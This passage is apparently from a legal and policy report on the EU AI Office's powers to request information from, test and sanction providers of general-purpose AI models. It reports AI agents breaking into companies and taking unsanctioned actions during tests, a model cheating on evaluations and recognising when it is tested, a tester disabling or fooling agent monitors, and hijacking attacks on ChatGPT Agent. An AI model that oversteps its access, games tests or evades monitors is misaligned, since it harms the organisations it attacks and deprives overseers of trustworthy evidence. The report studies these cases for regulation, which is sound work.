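It is less clear what happens to a provider that does not answer at all. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (2026), Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU, notes that the first letters were titled "Simple request for information". Under EU competition law, a company can be fined for misleading the Commission in response to a "simple" request, but not for ignoring it. Only a formal decision compels the company to answer.

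The AI Act makes no such distinction. Under Article 91 the provider "shall supply" the information, and Article 101 allows a fine if it does not. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, said before August that requests would become "mandatory", according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. However, Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* (2026) describes a procedure in which the Commission sends a second request if a company does not reply, and the company risks a fine only if it ignores that one too. If so, a company could gain several weeks by not replying to the first request.

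The law sets no minimum or maximum deadline for answering. The Commission has to balance the provider's interests against the need for a quick investigation. It may grant more time if the provider gives good reasons before the deadline expires and the delay would not harm the investigation. With one two-week extension, a two-week deadline becomes a month. The time starts on the next working day, and a document counts as received only on the day the Commission acknowledges it. The Commission treats a file that does not open as not received, but must give the company a reasonable time to correct the problem.

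Article 91 covers only the provider of the model. The Office cannot use it to obtain server logs from a company that a model attacked, billing records from the cloud company that trained the model, or notes from an outside evaluator. The Office can ask them to help voluntarily. A victim often has good reason to help, but a cloud company may not want to upset a large customer.

### The first requests, August to December 2026

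The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, 22 days after its powers began. Mätzler reports that providers of models with systemic risk had to answer additional questions about their duties under Article 55. In an interview with Euractiv that week, Virkkunen said the Commission wanted to know how companies prevent people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model's use after release.

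Reports differ on how many companies received these questions. Cornelißen writes that the Office sent requests to more than 30 providers, and Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026) gives the same figure. Euractiv reports that this many companies had to explain how they comply with copyright rules, but that only some developers of the most advanced models received questions about safety. Euractiv's version is more precise and draws on an interview with the commissioner, so the Office probably questioned well under 30 companies about safety in August.

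It is also uncertain whether OpenAI and Anthropic received the requests. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the requests did not go to every provider, because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with some. Cornelißen, citing Agence Europe, reports that they went mainly to companies not yet in informal contact with the Office. In September the Commission said it was in close contact with both OpenAI and Anthropic, but did not say whether either had received a formal request.

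The two names became public on 9 October, when the news story *KI-Angriffe* (2026) appeared. Virkkunen had told the German news agency dpa that the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies. On the same day, she told the scientific panel that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world, as Constantin reports. These statements could mean that OpenAI and Anthropic had received the August questions after all.

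But Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, relays a Bloomberg report that the Commission sent the requests to the two companies in October. Bloomberg's sources said the Commission wanted more detail about the break-ins and asked whether they had affected organisations in the EU.

A further report followed in November. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an article in the news outlet Rapporteur, which said the Commission had asked both companies for more information. The Commission wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. These questions overlap with those that Bloomberg dates to October, so the two reports may describe the same request.

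There is fairly good evidence of a formal request in October about the incidents. It is unclear whether OpenAI and Anthropic had also received the general safety questions in August. The table counts days from 22 July, when Inside IT reported that OpenAI had admitted its models attacked Hugging Face.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since 22 July |
|---|---|---|
| 31 July | Inside IT reports Anthropic's admission that its AI hacked three companies | 9 |
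| 2 August | The Commission's powers begin | 11 |
| 24 August | First formal requests to providers | 33 |
| 9 October | Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic become public | 79 |
| 24 November | Uuk summarises the report of additional questions | 125 |
| 4 December | The Commission is still assessing both companies' replies | 135 |

The table does not include OpenAI's own report to the AI Office. Euractiv referred to the report on 26 August, so the AI Office had received it by then, but the article's date does not show whether OpenAI met the five-day deadline.

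The Commission sent its first questions within 22 days, which was quick for a new authority. It was slower on the incidents themselves, taking somewhere between one and three months to send OpenAI and Anthropic a formal question about break-ins they had already admitted. By 4 December it had "only sent requests for information", a spokesperson told Bloomberg, though it was reportedly preparing formal proceedings for December or January.

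### Whether to start with dialogue

The Commission prefers to start with dialogue for good practical reasons. In a meeting, an official can ask an engineer a follow-up question and get the answer at once, while in a formal request the official has to specify in advance what information is needed. Companies may also be more open when their lawyers are not checking every sentence. Mätzler describes the Office's approach before August as very cooperative.

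Critics doubt that this is adequate for companies whose models have already broken into other organisations. By early October the Commission was facing criticism over the pace and resourcing of its enforcement (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, 2026). EU officials insisted that the law was powerful enough because it forces companies to assess and reduce risks, under threat of large fines or bans (Digital Journal, *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*, 2026).

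In November three civil society organisations, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, sent an open letter to the European Council. Two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell also signed it. According to Uuk's summary, the signatories want the Commission to follow up its requests with all its powers, including evaluations, fines and removal from the market. They also object that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and want the EU to be able to verify those claims, such as those about computing power and test results.

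The events of 2026 partly support the complaint about delay. If the August requests did skip companies already in dialogue, the two with the best-known incidents received formal requests later than companies with no known incident. The dialogue was still useful, because the Office had received documents from both companies and could see that the documents were insufficient. But the Office did not have to wait for this, because Article 91 does not require dialogue before a request. It can send a request on the day it learns of a serious incident and continue the dialogue while the company gathers its documents.

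The best argument against doing so is that companies might volunteer less if every admission led to a formal demand within days. This concern is serious for informal conversations about, say, a weakness a company has found in its own safeguards, but weaker for serious incidents, which companies have to report anyway. For those, an immediate request with a short deadline would probably be better than the sequence followed in 2026.

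Quicker requests would not resolve the letter's other objection, that a reply under Article 91 is the company's own account. The company can be fined for a false reply, but it may not know that its reply is false. For example, the Office might ask how often a company's models left their test environment during the year. The company could search its records and answer "three times" when its monitoring had missed two further cases. The Office would have nothing to check the answer against.

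Officials can reduce this problem by demanding the original logs instead of a summary, and by comparing them with records from victims, whistleblowers and outside evaluators. But the logs will not show an escape that the company never recorded. The Office also cannot compel a cloud company to confirm how much computing power a training run used. Test results are easier to verify, because the Office can repeat the tests if it has access to the model.

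## Testing the model

Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate a model to check the provider's account of it. As of 4 December 2026, the Office had sent only requests for information and had not used this power. The evidence on how long tests take and what they reveal therefore comes from evaluations that companies agreed to or that testers ran on models anyone can download.

### The two grounds for an evaluation

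Before evaluating a model, the Office must consult the AI Board, and it needs one of two grounds. The first is to judge whether the provider complies with the Act, but only if the information the Office has gathered under Article 91 is insufficient. The second is to investigate a systemic risk at EU level, "in particular" after an alert from the scientific panel. Christoph mentions the second ground only in connection with an alert, but the words "in particular" mean the Office can act without one.

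The Office can use the first ground only if it has already requested documents and the information is insufficient. This requirement exists because an evaluation is more intrusive than a request. Outsiders handle the company's most valuable asset, and its engineers have to help them.

The Office can get everything it asked for from a provider and still not know whether the provider assessed the risk properly. For example, the provider might truthfully report that its model failed to break into any of 50 test servers, and its documents might show that the model had only one attempt at each server and no tools.

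Read literally, the condition covers only information from formal requests. OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered documents after the break-ins of 2026, and the Office found them inadequate, but that finding would not satisfy the condition. The companies' replies to the later formal requests could satisfy it if the Office found them inadequate too, but it was still assessing them in early December.

The second ground has no such condition. Since frontier models are by definition models with systemic risk, the Office could go straight to testing one, provided it can say which risk it is investigating. This is the better route when time is short. The Office may hold a structured dialogue about the provider's tests and safeguards before it requests access, but it does not have to.

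### What access the Commission can demand

Under the procedural regulation of July 2026, the European Commission requests access by a formal decision. The decision must specify the technical means, tools and components that the provider has to make available, the conditions and the time limit. It may also set a minimum speed and capacity. These minimums matter for tests of AI agents, which can involve hundreds of long runs. A test of 300 four-hour runs takes 60 hours if the provider allows 20 at a time, but 25 days if it allows two.

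The simplest form of access is an application programming interface (API), which lets a tester's software send instructions to the model and receive its answers. The Commission can also ask for internal access, source code, the model's weights (its parameters) and the infrastructure that hosts the model. It can ask to inspect and change the state of the system while the model is running. In principle, it can demand access to everything the provider's employees can use, and more.

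The access must suit the purpose of the evaluation, so the Commission could hardly demand a model's weights to find out how often a chatbot gives medical advice. The provider must also remove technical constraints that would materially impede the test. For example, a filter that blocks every question about pathogens would prevent evaluators from measuring what information about biological weapons a model contains.

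The Commission may also require the provider to stop logging the testers' activity, as far as necessary to keep the evaluation confidential and sound. A provider that could read the test questions would learn what the Office suspects and could train its next model to do well on them.

Switching off the logs makes it harder to catch agents that misbehave. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) carried out 122 test runs with Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 25–28 July 2026. It recorded 19 unsanctioned actions, and some agents reached real systems, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*. AISI found no resulting harm. The AI Office will need good monitoring of its own if it has a company's logging switched off.

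The regulation sets no standard period for granting access, and a provider can ask for an extension, as it can with a request for information. Cornelißen lists refusal of access among the grounds for a fine under Article 101. That article sets a single maximum for all its grounds, 3% of turnover or €15 million, which contradicts Christoph's maximum of 1% of turnover for refusal.

### Who may do the testing

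The Commission can test a model with its own staff or appoint independent experts. It can find experts through an open call, and may use the call to set up a standing list it can later choose from without a further procedure. It can also appoint members of the scientific panel directly or hire experts through ordinary public procurement.

To judge an expert's independence, the Commission must consider whether the expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with any AI provider. It must also consider earlier appointments as an evaluator for the Commission, and any contracts with the provider concerned or its competitors over at least the previous 12 months. None of these factors automatically disqualifies an expert. Experts must also declare their interests and protect the provider's secrets.

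The provider can object to an expert but cannot veto the appointment. The Commission may end an appointment if the objection "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert does not meet the criteria. It may also do so if the expert's security measures become inadequate, or if changed circumstances put the expert's independence in serious doubt.

These rules are awkward because there are so few qualified testers. One of the most experienced is METR, an American nonprofit that measures how well AI models work autonomously. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists evaluations in partnership with OpenAI in June 2026 and Anthropic in September 2026. METR accepts no payment for this work, but companies give it free access to their models. It tested OpenAI's model under a non-disclosure agreement. The Commission would have to take that contract into account if it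 wanted METR to evaluate an OpenAI model before mid-2027.

Applying the criteria strictly may exclude many of the people who know how to test a frontier model, but if the Commission is lenient, it may appoint evaluators who need the provider's goodwill for their other work. It already accepts some ties of this kind in advisers, since METR provides technical assistance to the AI Office.

### Speed against depth

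The AI Office's own staff can start testing as soon as they have access to the model. Outside experts can bring tests that took years to develop, but selection, security checks and contracts may take weeks. The Office could avoid most of this delay by building a standing list of experts before it needs them.

How much access testers get involves a similar choice. Companies already sell access through APIs, so testers could have basic access within a day. However, the safeguards on the version sold may hide dangerous abilities. For its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) also received a version without these safeguards and the model's raw reasoning, the text it writes while working on a problem. A company can supply both through an API, so testers learn much more in little extra time.

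Deeper access has also helped testers find weaknesses in safeguards. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, AISI used non-public versions of GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, and the reasoning of OpenAI's safety monitor, to find more than a dozen vulnerabilities in OpenAI's protections against biological misuse. The firm also reports that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body, found two new flaws in ChatGPT Agent and combined them with a method of hijacking the agent. The combined attack succeeded about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

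Testers with access to the weights can do even more. They can retrain the model to bring out abilities it has not shown, or examine its internal processing for signs that it recognises a test. But they need powerful computers in a secure facility, and preparing the facility could easily take longer than the test. If the weights were stolen, anyone could end up with the model. RUSI (2026), a British defence think tank, has published a matrix that matches types of access to their security risks.

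The Office must also decide how many risks to test. Suppose a cyber test takes three weeks and a biological test takes five. Two teams working in parallel can finish both in five weeks, while a single team needs eight. If the Office tests only cyber abilities, it can finish in three weeks, but it must rely on the provider's own claims about biological risk.

Tests that use more computing also produce better evidence. AISI warned in July 2026 that low-budget tests can understate a model's cyber abilities, and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive" (MLex, *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns*, 2026).

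A first evaluation would probably work best if experts from a standing list tested for one risk, through an API and on a version of the model without safeguards. The Office could ask for the weights later if the results were suspicious or inconclusive.

### How long evaluations have taken

Published evaluations rarely give a full timeline. Some reports mention when the testers received access, others when they ran the tests or published the results. In April 2026, for example, AISI released its findings on Anthropic's Mythos Preview six days after the company announced the model, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). AISI may have started work well before the announcement.

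METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), listed in the table, covers models that four companies were using internally. According to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*, a METR tester also worked inside Anthropic for three weeks in a separate collaboration, and METR included the findings in the *Frontier Risk Report*.

| Date | Tester and model | Subject | Known timing |
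|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | METR, GPT-4.5 | Ability to complete long tasks | Access one week before release |
| August 2025 | METR, GPT-5 | Automated AI research, self-replication, sabotage | Access four weeks before release |
| February–March 2026 | METR, internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI | Agents running without permission inside the company | Assessment window of four weeks |
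| Early 2026 | METR, Anthropic's monitoring systems | Whether an agent could evade monitoring | Three weeks on site |
| April 2026 | AISI, Mythos Preview | Safety testing | Findings six days after announcement |
| July 2026 | AISI, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | Cyber tests, 122 runs | Four days of runs |

A prepared team can therefore do useful work on a narrow question in one to four weeks. That fits the 20 business days the Code gives as an example for a provider's own tests. But the figures leave out some or all of the preparation and writing, and the access periods before release reflect what companies offered rather than what the testers needed. The first evaluation that the Office compels will probably take longer, because the Office and the provider will have to settle many practical questions they have not settled before.

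The time a model spends taking a test may be a small part of the total time testing requires. On 1 December 2026 AISI published the results of Zero Energy, a new test that simulates a company network with no planted weaknesses. OpenAI models solved it in five hours (Euronews, *OpenAI models crack UK's toughest hacking test in five hours*, 2026). Much of the effort goes into building a test that the best models cannot easily pass, and the next generation of models may make that test useless.

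Regulators can download and test open-weight models without the developer's help. CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, in April 2026, according to NIST, the US standards agency to which CAISI belongs. METR has tested several Chinese models without any involvement by their developers. The AI Office could do the same, and would need a formal decision only to obtain what the developer has not published, such as training records or unreleased versions.

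### Europe's access to Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra

The EU has already waited a long time for access to a frontier model. In spring 2026, the Commission met Anthropic at least three times without getting access to Mythos Preview, according to a New York Times report cited by R&D World. Anthropic had withheld the model from general release because it was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. AISI was the only government body outside the United States that could test it.

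Anthropic released the successor, Mythos 5, to selected partners in June. At about that time it promised ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, access to the model, but ENISA received it only three months later (Nieuws.nl's *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI* (2026)). On 10 September the Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, confirmed that ENISA was testing the model and said it had previously received OpenAI's latest models, including GPT-6 Astra (The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026)).

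By then Anthropic had a newer version, Mythos 5.1, which ENISA still could not access. *EU Gets Access to Anthropic Cyber AI* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes the access to Mythos 5 as a chance for European officials to examine the model without relying solely on its developer's assessments.

Anthropic may not have caused the delay alone. Cornelißen mentions that the United States blocked Mythos 5 in June, which may have made the model harder to share abroad.

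This was almost certainly not an evaluation under Article 92, because Regnier credited "constructive engagement" with Anthropic and ENISA is a separate agency from the AI Office. The Commission's powers began on 2 August, 39 days before the announcement, so it could not have compelled access for most of the three months. The case is better evidence of how long negotiations can last than of how long a formal decision would take.

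### Voluntary tests before release, compelled tests after it

Voluntary testing is valuable because the company can still change its plans. If a tester finds a flaw two weeks before release, the company can fix it before anyone exploits it. In the United States, CAISI has agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI for this kind of testing, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The agreements build on earlier partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic and also cover tests after release, according to CIO Dive.

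The drawback of voluntary testing is that the company can refuse. Anthropic's decision not to let AISI test Mythos 5.1 before release caused concern within the British government, according to a Financial Times report cited in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026). The UK's AI minister has defended the voluntary system but has not ruled out legislation, eWeek reports. The public may not learn of a refusal. When a member of parliament asked in January 2026 which companies had given AISI early access, the minister replied that the government does not give "a running commentary" on testing (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

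Voluntary testers also depend on the companies when they publish. In METR's four-company assessment, any participant could have withdrawn without the public knowing. METR controlled its conclusions but admits leaving out some unflattering claims that were neither central nor easy to defend, partly to preserve its working relationships. In METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions based on confidential information. METR says OpenAI did not use its review to change any conclusions, but warns the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

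Under Article 92, a provider can neither withdraw nor approve the findings. The Office chooses the question and the testers, and can fine a provider that refuses access. But the Office will normally use this power after release, when a flaw may already have done harm. Tests before and after release therefore complement each other, and the Office should not give up later tests just because a company allows early ones.

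### What a test can and cannot establish

Tests are better at showing that a model is dangerous than that it is safe. A model that breaks into a realistic test network has shown that it can, but if it fails, the testing may simply have been poor. The same is true of a provider's own tests.

The Office's own tests are useful for checking compliance. Suppose a provider states in its Model Report that its model solves 5% of a set of hacking tasks, but the Office's testers get it to solve 60% with ordinary tools. The Office would then have strong evidence that the provider's testing was inadequate, whatever the provider says about its methods.

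Tests of a model's abilities do not directly measure the harm it would cause. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states that the testers switched off the models' cyber safeguards. The results therefore show what someone who bypassed the safeguards could do with the models, not what ordinary users can do. AISI also says that its earlier test networks lacked active defenders, so success there may overstate the danger to a well-defended company.

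Even measuring ability has become harder. METR's main measure is the "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the answer. The result depends heavily on how METR treats these cases:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol |
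|---|---|
| Counted as failure | 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40) |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours (13 to 11,400) |
| Counted as success | More than 270 hours |

METR considers none of these figures reliable. Seven months earlier, the choice of how to count cheating had made little difference. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI programming model, METR's estimate was 2 hours 42 minutes if cheating counted as failure and 3 hours 50 minutes if it counted as success. A regulator that set a limit of, say, 40 hours could have classified the older model with confidence, but would have had to argue about the newer one.

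Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about its test environment. A model that does this might hide an ability or follow rules it would break elsewhere. Testers can look for hidden abilities by retraining the model or comparing its results with those of similar models. It is much harder to establish how a model behaves when it thinks nobody is checking, because any test is itself a check that the model may recognise.

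METR found the model's open misbehaviour somewhat reassuring, because it suggests that OpenAI would also notice more dangerous tendencies. If a future model misbehaved much less, METR would worry that it had learned to avoid detection. A good result could mean that training had made the model either safer or better at hiding its misbehaviour. METR argues that a traditional evaluation before release cannot determine which, because that requires deep access to the company's internal systems.

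Some conclusions also depend on what the company tells the testers. When METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it relied on OpenAI's assurances that the company had not artificially suppressed relevant abilities or directly trained the model to hide misaligned reasoning. METR did not verify these assurances. The AI Office is in a stronger position because it can demand the training records under Article 91 and fine the company for a false answer.

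### Staff and money

Before the AI Office's powers began, Agence Europe put its staff at 140, of whom about 40 apparently work on enforcing the rules for models. Christoph calls the unit that oversees models with systemic risk small, and the supply of qualified independent evaluators even smaller. He cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommends at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The July 2026 amendment has given the Office more work on AI systems.

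The Office cannot test everything with 40 people. As a rough calculation, suppose eight companies each release four important models a year and the Office tests each model for the four compulsory risks. That makes 128 tests. If each test takes four people four weeks, the total is 2,048 weeks of work, or about 47 people working 44 weeks a year. Those people would have no time to read Model Reports, follow up incidents or prepare cases. The programme would be feasible with 160 staff, but with 40 the Office has to choose a few models and rely on contractors.

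In 2025 the Commission invited bids for about €9 million of outside technical help with AI safety, divided into subjects such as cyber offence and loss of control. It is unclear how much of this will pay for evaluations under Article 92, or how many of the AI Office's own staff can test a frontier model. Britain is ahead here, with what its government calls the largest testing team of any government-backed AI body.

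### Evaluators inside the company

The AI Office is now considering a different approach, "embedded evaluations", in which independent evaluators work with a company over an extended period and have access similar to an employee's. They could study internal models, systems and documents, and talk to staff. The European Commission's *Call for participants* of 27 November 2026 asks experts for proposals, which will be discussed at an online workshop in January 2027. Hungary has proposed placing the EU's own teams inside AI companies.

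METR's work at Anthropic shows what such access can add. A tester took the place of an AI agent and tried to get past the software Anthropic uses to monitor its agents. According to METR (2026), the tester disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But if the software had also monitored the tester's notes and brainstorming, it would have caught the attempt almost immediately. METR concluded that current models would find it very hard to evade the monitors. An ordinary test through an API could not have produced this finding, because the finding concerns Anthropic's defences.

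An embedded evaluator could also follow risks that arise between releases. METR's assessment of the four companies covered how they used AI internally, whether or not they planned to sell the models. METR found that agents could plausibly start small unauthorised operations but could not make them hard to shut down. It ran a second exercise from August to October 2026.

The Commission could compel only part of an embedded evaluation. Its July regulation allows employee-level access, but only to a model under evaluation. It has to request documents and written answers under Article 91, and companies could argue that neither power covers unreleased models. For now, a full embedded evaluation would need the company's consent, which the company might give to meet the Code's requirement for outside evaluators.

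The Office's questions for the workshop include what evaluators may publish and on what grounds a company may delay or redact their reports. These questions matter more for embedded evaluators than for others, because almost everything they see is confidential. They could also grow reluctant to criticise people they work with every day. The workshop may therefore discuss rotating evaluators between companies and requiring a waiting period before they can take a job at a company they have assessed.

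## Ordering changes, withdrawal and fines

If documents or tests reveal a problem, the Commission can require corrective measures under Article 93, up to withdrawal of the model, and can fine the provider under Article 101. A newer and legally doubtful rule also lets the Commission stop a model in an emergency before opening a case. By 4 December 2026, it had used none of these powers.

### From compliance steps to recall

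The Commission may request measures only "where necessary and appropriate". The European Commission's text of Article 93 adds further conditions for some measures but not for others:

| Measure | Further condition | Evaluation under Article 92 needed first? |
|---|---|---|
| Steps to comply with the Act | The duties must be those "set out in Articles 53 and 54" | No |
| Measures to reduce a risk | An evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk at Union level" | Yes |
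| Restriction, withdrawal or recall of the model | None | No |

Articles 53 and 54 contain the basic duties of all providers of general-purpose models, with some exceptions for open-source models. Providers must document the model, inform the companies that build on it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. Article 55 contains the additional duties for models with systemic risk, but this part of Article 93 does not mention it. The Commission can therefore request that a company publish a missing summary of its training data, but cannot use the same provision to make it repeat a poor test for biological weapons risk.

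The legislature may not have intended this gap. Mishcon's *Article 94* reproduces a recital that refers to enforcing "the obligations" in general, but a recital cannot add an article to the list.

The Commission must evaluate a model before it can request measures to reduce a systemic risk. Suppose a model breaks into three companies and its developer admits it. Even if officials are convinced that the model needs better safeguards, the Commission cannot request them until it has consulted the AI Board, run an evaluation and found cause for serious concern. The Act does not specify how thorough the evaluation must be, so a narrow test lasting a week or two might be enough if the result is clear.

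Restriction, withdrawal and recall have no such condition, although they are the most drastic measures. Article 3 of the Act defines withdrawal and recall only for AI systems, but its definitions are a reasonable guide for models. Withdrawal stops a product from reaching new customers, while a recall also takes it away from existing ones or disables it. Recalling a hosted model would mean switching off access, but recalling an open-weight model would be much harder because people may already have copies. A restriction could be milder, such as limiting a model to vetted security firms.

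Oddly, the Commission needs an evaluation to ask for a better filter but not to take the whole model off the market. The difference is probably smaller in practice, because a provider could argue in court that a milder measure than withdrawal would have worked, so the Commission would need good evidence for a withdrawal too. That evidence could come from incident reports or the provider's own documents instead of an evaluation.

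The Commission might also use a restriction to obtain safeguards, for example by limiting a model to vetted customers until the provider improves its filter. The provider would object that this circumvents the evaluation requirement, and a court might agree.

Although Article 93 uses the word "request", a provider that does not comply risks a fine. The Commission cannot itself switch off a model, so a withdrawal only works if the provider carries it out.

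### Dialogue and binding commitments

The AI Office may hold a structured dialogue with a provider before the Commission requests a measure. The dialogue is optional, but Cornelißen expects it to be the normal first step.

During the dialogue, the provider of a model with systemic risk can offer commitments to reduce the risk. The Commission can then make the commitments binding by a formal decision and declare that there are no further grounds for action. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, under which a company can offer to change its behaviour and the Commission can end the investigation without finding an infringement.

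After a break-in, for instance, a provider might commit to running all its cyber tests on networks without internet access and having an outside firm check the isolation before each test. Article 93 does not require an evaluation before the Commission accepts such a commitment. Commitments may therefore be the quickest way to get binding safeguards if the provider is willing.

The drawback is that the provider proposes the terms and the Commission gives up its case in return. Christoph warns that if the first dialogues produce only vague assurances, providers will conclude that the Office wants to avoid confrontation. A commitment to "strengthen monitoring" would be almost impossible to enforce, but officials could check a commitment to review every alert within 24 hours.

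If a provider breaks a binding commitment, the Commission can reopen a case it has closed. It is less clear whether it can fine the provider for breaking the commitment, because Article 101 penalises failure to comply with a measure "requested under Article 93", and commitments are offered by the provider. The Commission could still fine the provider for the original infringement.

### The right to be heard

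Article 94 gives model providers the procedural rights in Article 18 of Regulation (EU) 2019/1020, the EU's general law on market surveillance of products. Under Article 18, an authority must give a company at least 10 working days to comment before taking a measure against it. The authority must also state the exact grounds for the measure and tell the company how to appeal.

The authority can act before hearing the company if the need to protect health, safety or another public interest covered by the law leaves no time for a hearing. It must then hear the company as soon as possible and promptly review the measure.

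An ordinary withdrawal therefore requires at least two weeks' warning. In an emergency, the Commission could request one on the day it learned of the danger, if it already had enough evidence to show that withdrawal was necessary.

### Interim measures

Article 5(3) of Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755, the European Commission's procedural regulation of July 2026, gives the Commission a separate emergency power to order interim measures against a provider before opening proceedings that could lead to a fine. The matter must be urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest covered by the Act. The Commission must also make a "prima facie finding of an infringement", meaning that on a first examination the evidence points to a breach. Competition law uses the same phrase, and there the EU's courts do not require the certainty needed for a final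 decision.

The measures may include "preventing a general-purpose AI model from being made available on the market". The wording also covers a model that nobody in the EU has used yet, so in theory the Commission can stop a release.

This is still far from prior approval, because the model goes on sale unless the Commission discovers a probable infringement, shows that the matter is urgent and adopts a decision in time.

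The main obstacle is evidence. Suppose a company plans to release a model on Friday 12 March 2027. On Monday 8 March, an employee sends the AI Office the results of an internal test in which the model helped novices produce a known pathogen. The company's Framework requires certain safeguards for a model with this ability, and the employee reports that they are not ready. The Office already has the Framework, and the two documents together could support a prima facie finding that the company has failed to reduce a systemic risk. The release date makes the matter urgent.

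Without the employee, the Commission would probably have no case, because the Model Report is not due before the day of release. The Office could demand the test results earlier under Article 91, but only if it had a reason to ask and set a short deadline.

The power is also less useful against a dangerous model whose provider appears to have followed the rules, because a high score on a hacking test is not an infringement. The Commission could argue that releasing the model with weak safeguards breaches the provider's duty under Article 55 to reduce systemic risks. But it would then have to show within days that the safeguards were inadequate, against a provider that knows the model much better.

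Before release, the power also depends on when a provider's duties begin, which is still disputed. The Commission's view is that poor risk management can be an infringement during development, but on the opposing view the Commission would have to wait for the launch. The duty to notify can fall due before release on either view, so a company that kept a frontier model secret from the Commission could commit an infringement before launch. However, a missing notification does not by itself show a risk of serious damage.

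The rule has other weaknesses. It sets no maximum duration for an interim measure. It applies only "before opening proceedings", so on a literal reading the Commission cannot use it when a danger emerges during a case. Article 101 also does not list ignoring an interim measure as a ground for a fine. The order would be legally binding, but a company that ignored it might be fined only for the original infringement.

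### Can an implementing regulation create this power?

The Act's articles on models do not mention interim measures. The Commission introduced them in an implementing regulation. Such a regulation may set out how to apply a law but may not add to the law or change it. This one cites Articles 92(6) and 101(6) of the Act as its legal basis.

CCIA Europe, a trade association for computer, communications and internet companies, argued in its response to the draft, *Consultation on detailed arrangements on GPAI model evaluations and proceedings* (2026), that Article 5(3) exceeds the Act and should be deleted. It said that the Act and the market surveillance regulation grant such powers only for AI systems. The regulation's recitals do not explain or defend the power. The rest of this subsection is therefore the author's own analysis of the legal texts and earlier cases.

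The wording of the two provisions supports CCIA Europe's position. Article 92(6), in the European Commission's text, lets the Commission set out arrangements and conditions for evaluations, and keeping a model off the market is not an evaluation. Article 101(6) covers arrangements and "procedural safeguards" for proceedings that may lead to a fine. Interim measures come before those proceedings, and an order to stop selling a product does not protect the company that sells it.

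The Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, and Article 8(1) of the EU's main competition regulation also expressly grant interim powers. The Commission used the competition power in June 2026, giving Meta five days to reopen WhatsApp to rival AI assistants free of charge, according to Agence Europe's *Meta has five days to restore free access to its WhatsApp platform*. Since the legislature expressly granted interim powers in these other laws, its silence on them in the AI Act looks deliberate.

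The best argument for the Commission is that Article 5(3) creates no new power and only explains how the Commission will use Article 93 in an emergency. Article 93 already allows the Commission to restrict or withdraw a model without an evaluation, and Article 94 already allows urgent action before a hearing. Article 5(3) also describes urgency in almost the same words as the market surveillance regulation.

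There is also a helpful precedent in the *Camera Care* case of 1980, where the Court of Justice accepted that the Commission could order interim measures in competition cases, although the regulation then in force did not mention them. The court reasoned that without such measures, the power to end an infringement could become ineffective before the Commission reached a decision. The same could happen if a dangerous model spread while officials prepared their case. However, the court derived the power from the main competition regulation, so the precedent supports an implied power in Article 93 better than a power that the Commission wrote into its own procedural rules.

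The Commission would have a weak legal position if it relied on Article 5(3) alone. It would be safer to base an emergency order on Article 93, cite the urgency exception and hear the provider immediately afterwards. Defying the order would then clearly be a ground for a fine. However, Article 93 does not mention prima facie evidence, so a court might expect fuller proof that the measure was necessary.

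A provider could challenge either kind of order in the EU's General Court, but the order would stay in force unless the provider asked for a suspension and the court granted it. Even an order with a doubtful legal basis could therefore delay a release while the judges considered it.

The Commission has a firmer legal basis for acting against a company's own chatbot. The July 2026 amendment gives the AI Office the powers of a market surveillance authority over most AI systems that companies build on their own models, including powers of restriction, withdrawal and recall (Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The Office could use these powers if the chatbot itself broke the rules for AI systems or posed a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. But this would not stop other companies from offering products built on the same model.

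### From opening a case to a fine

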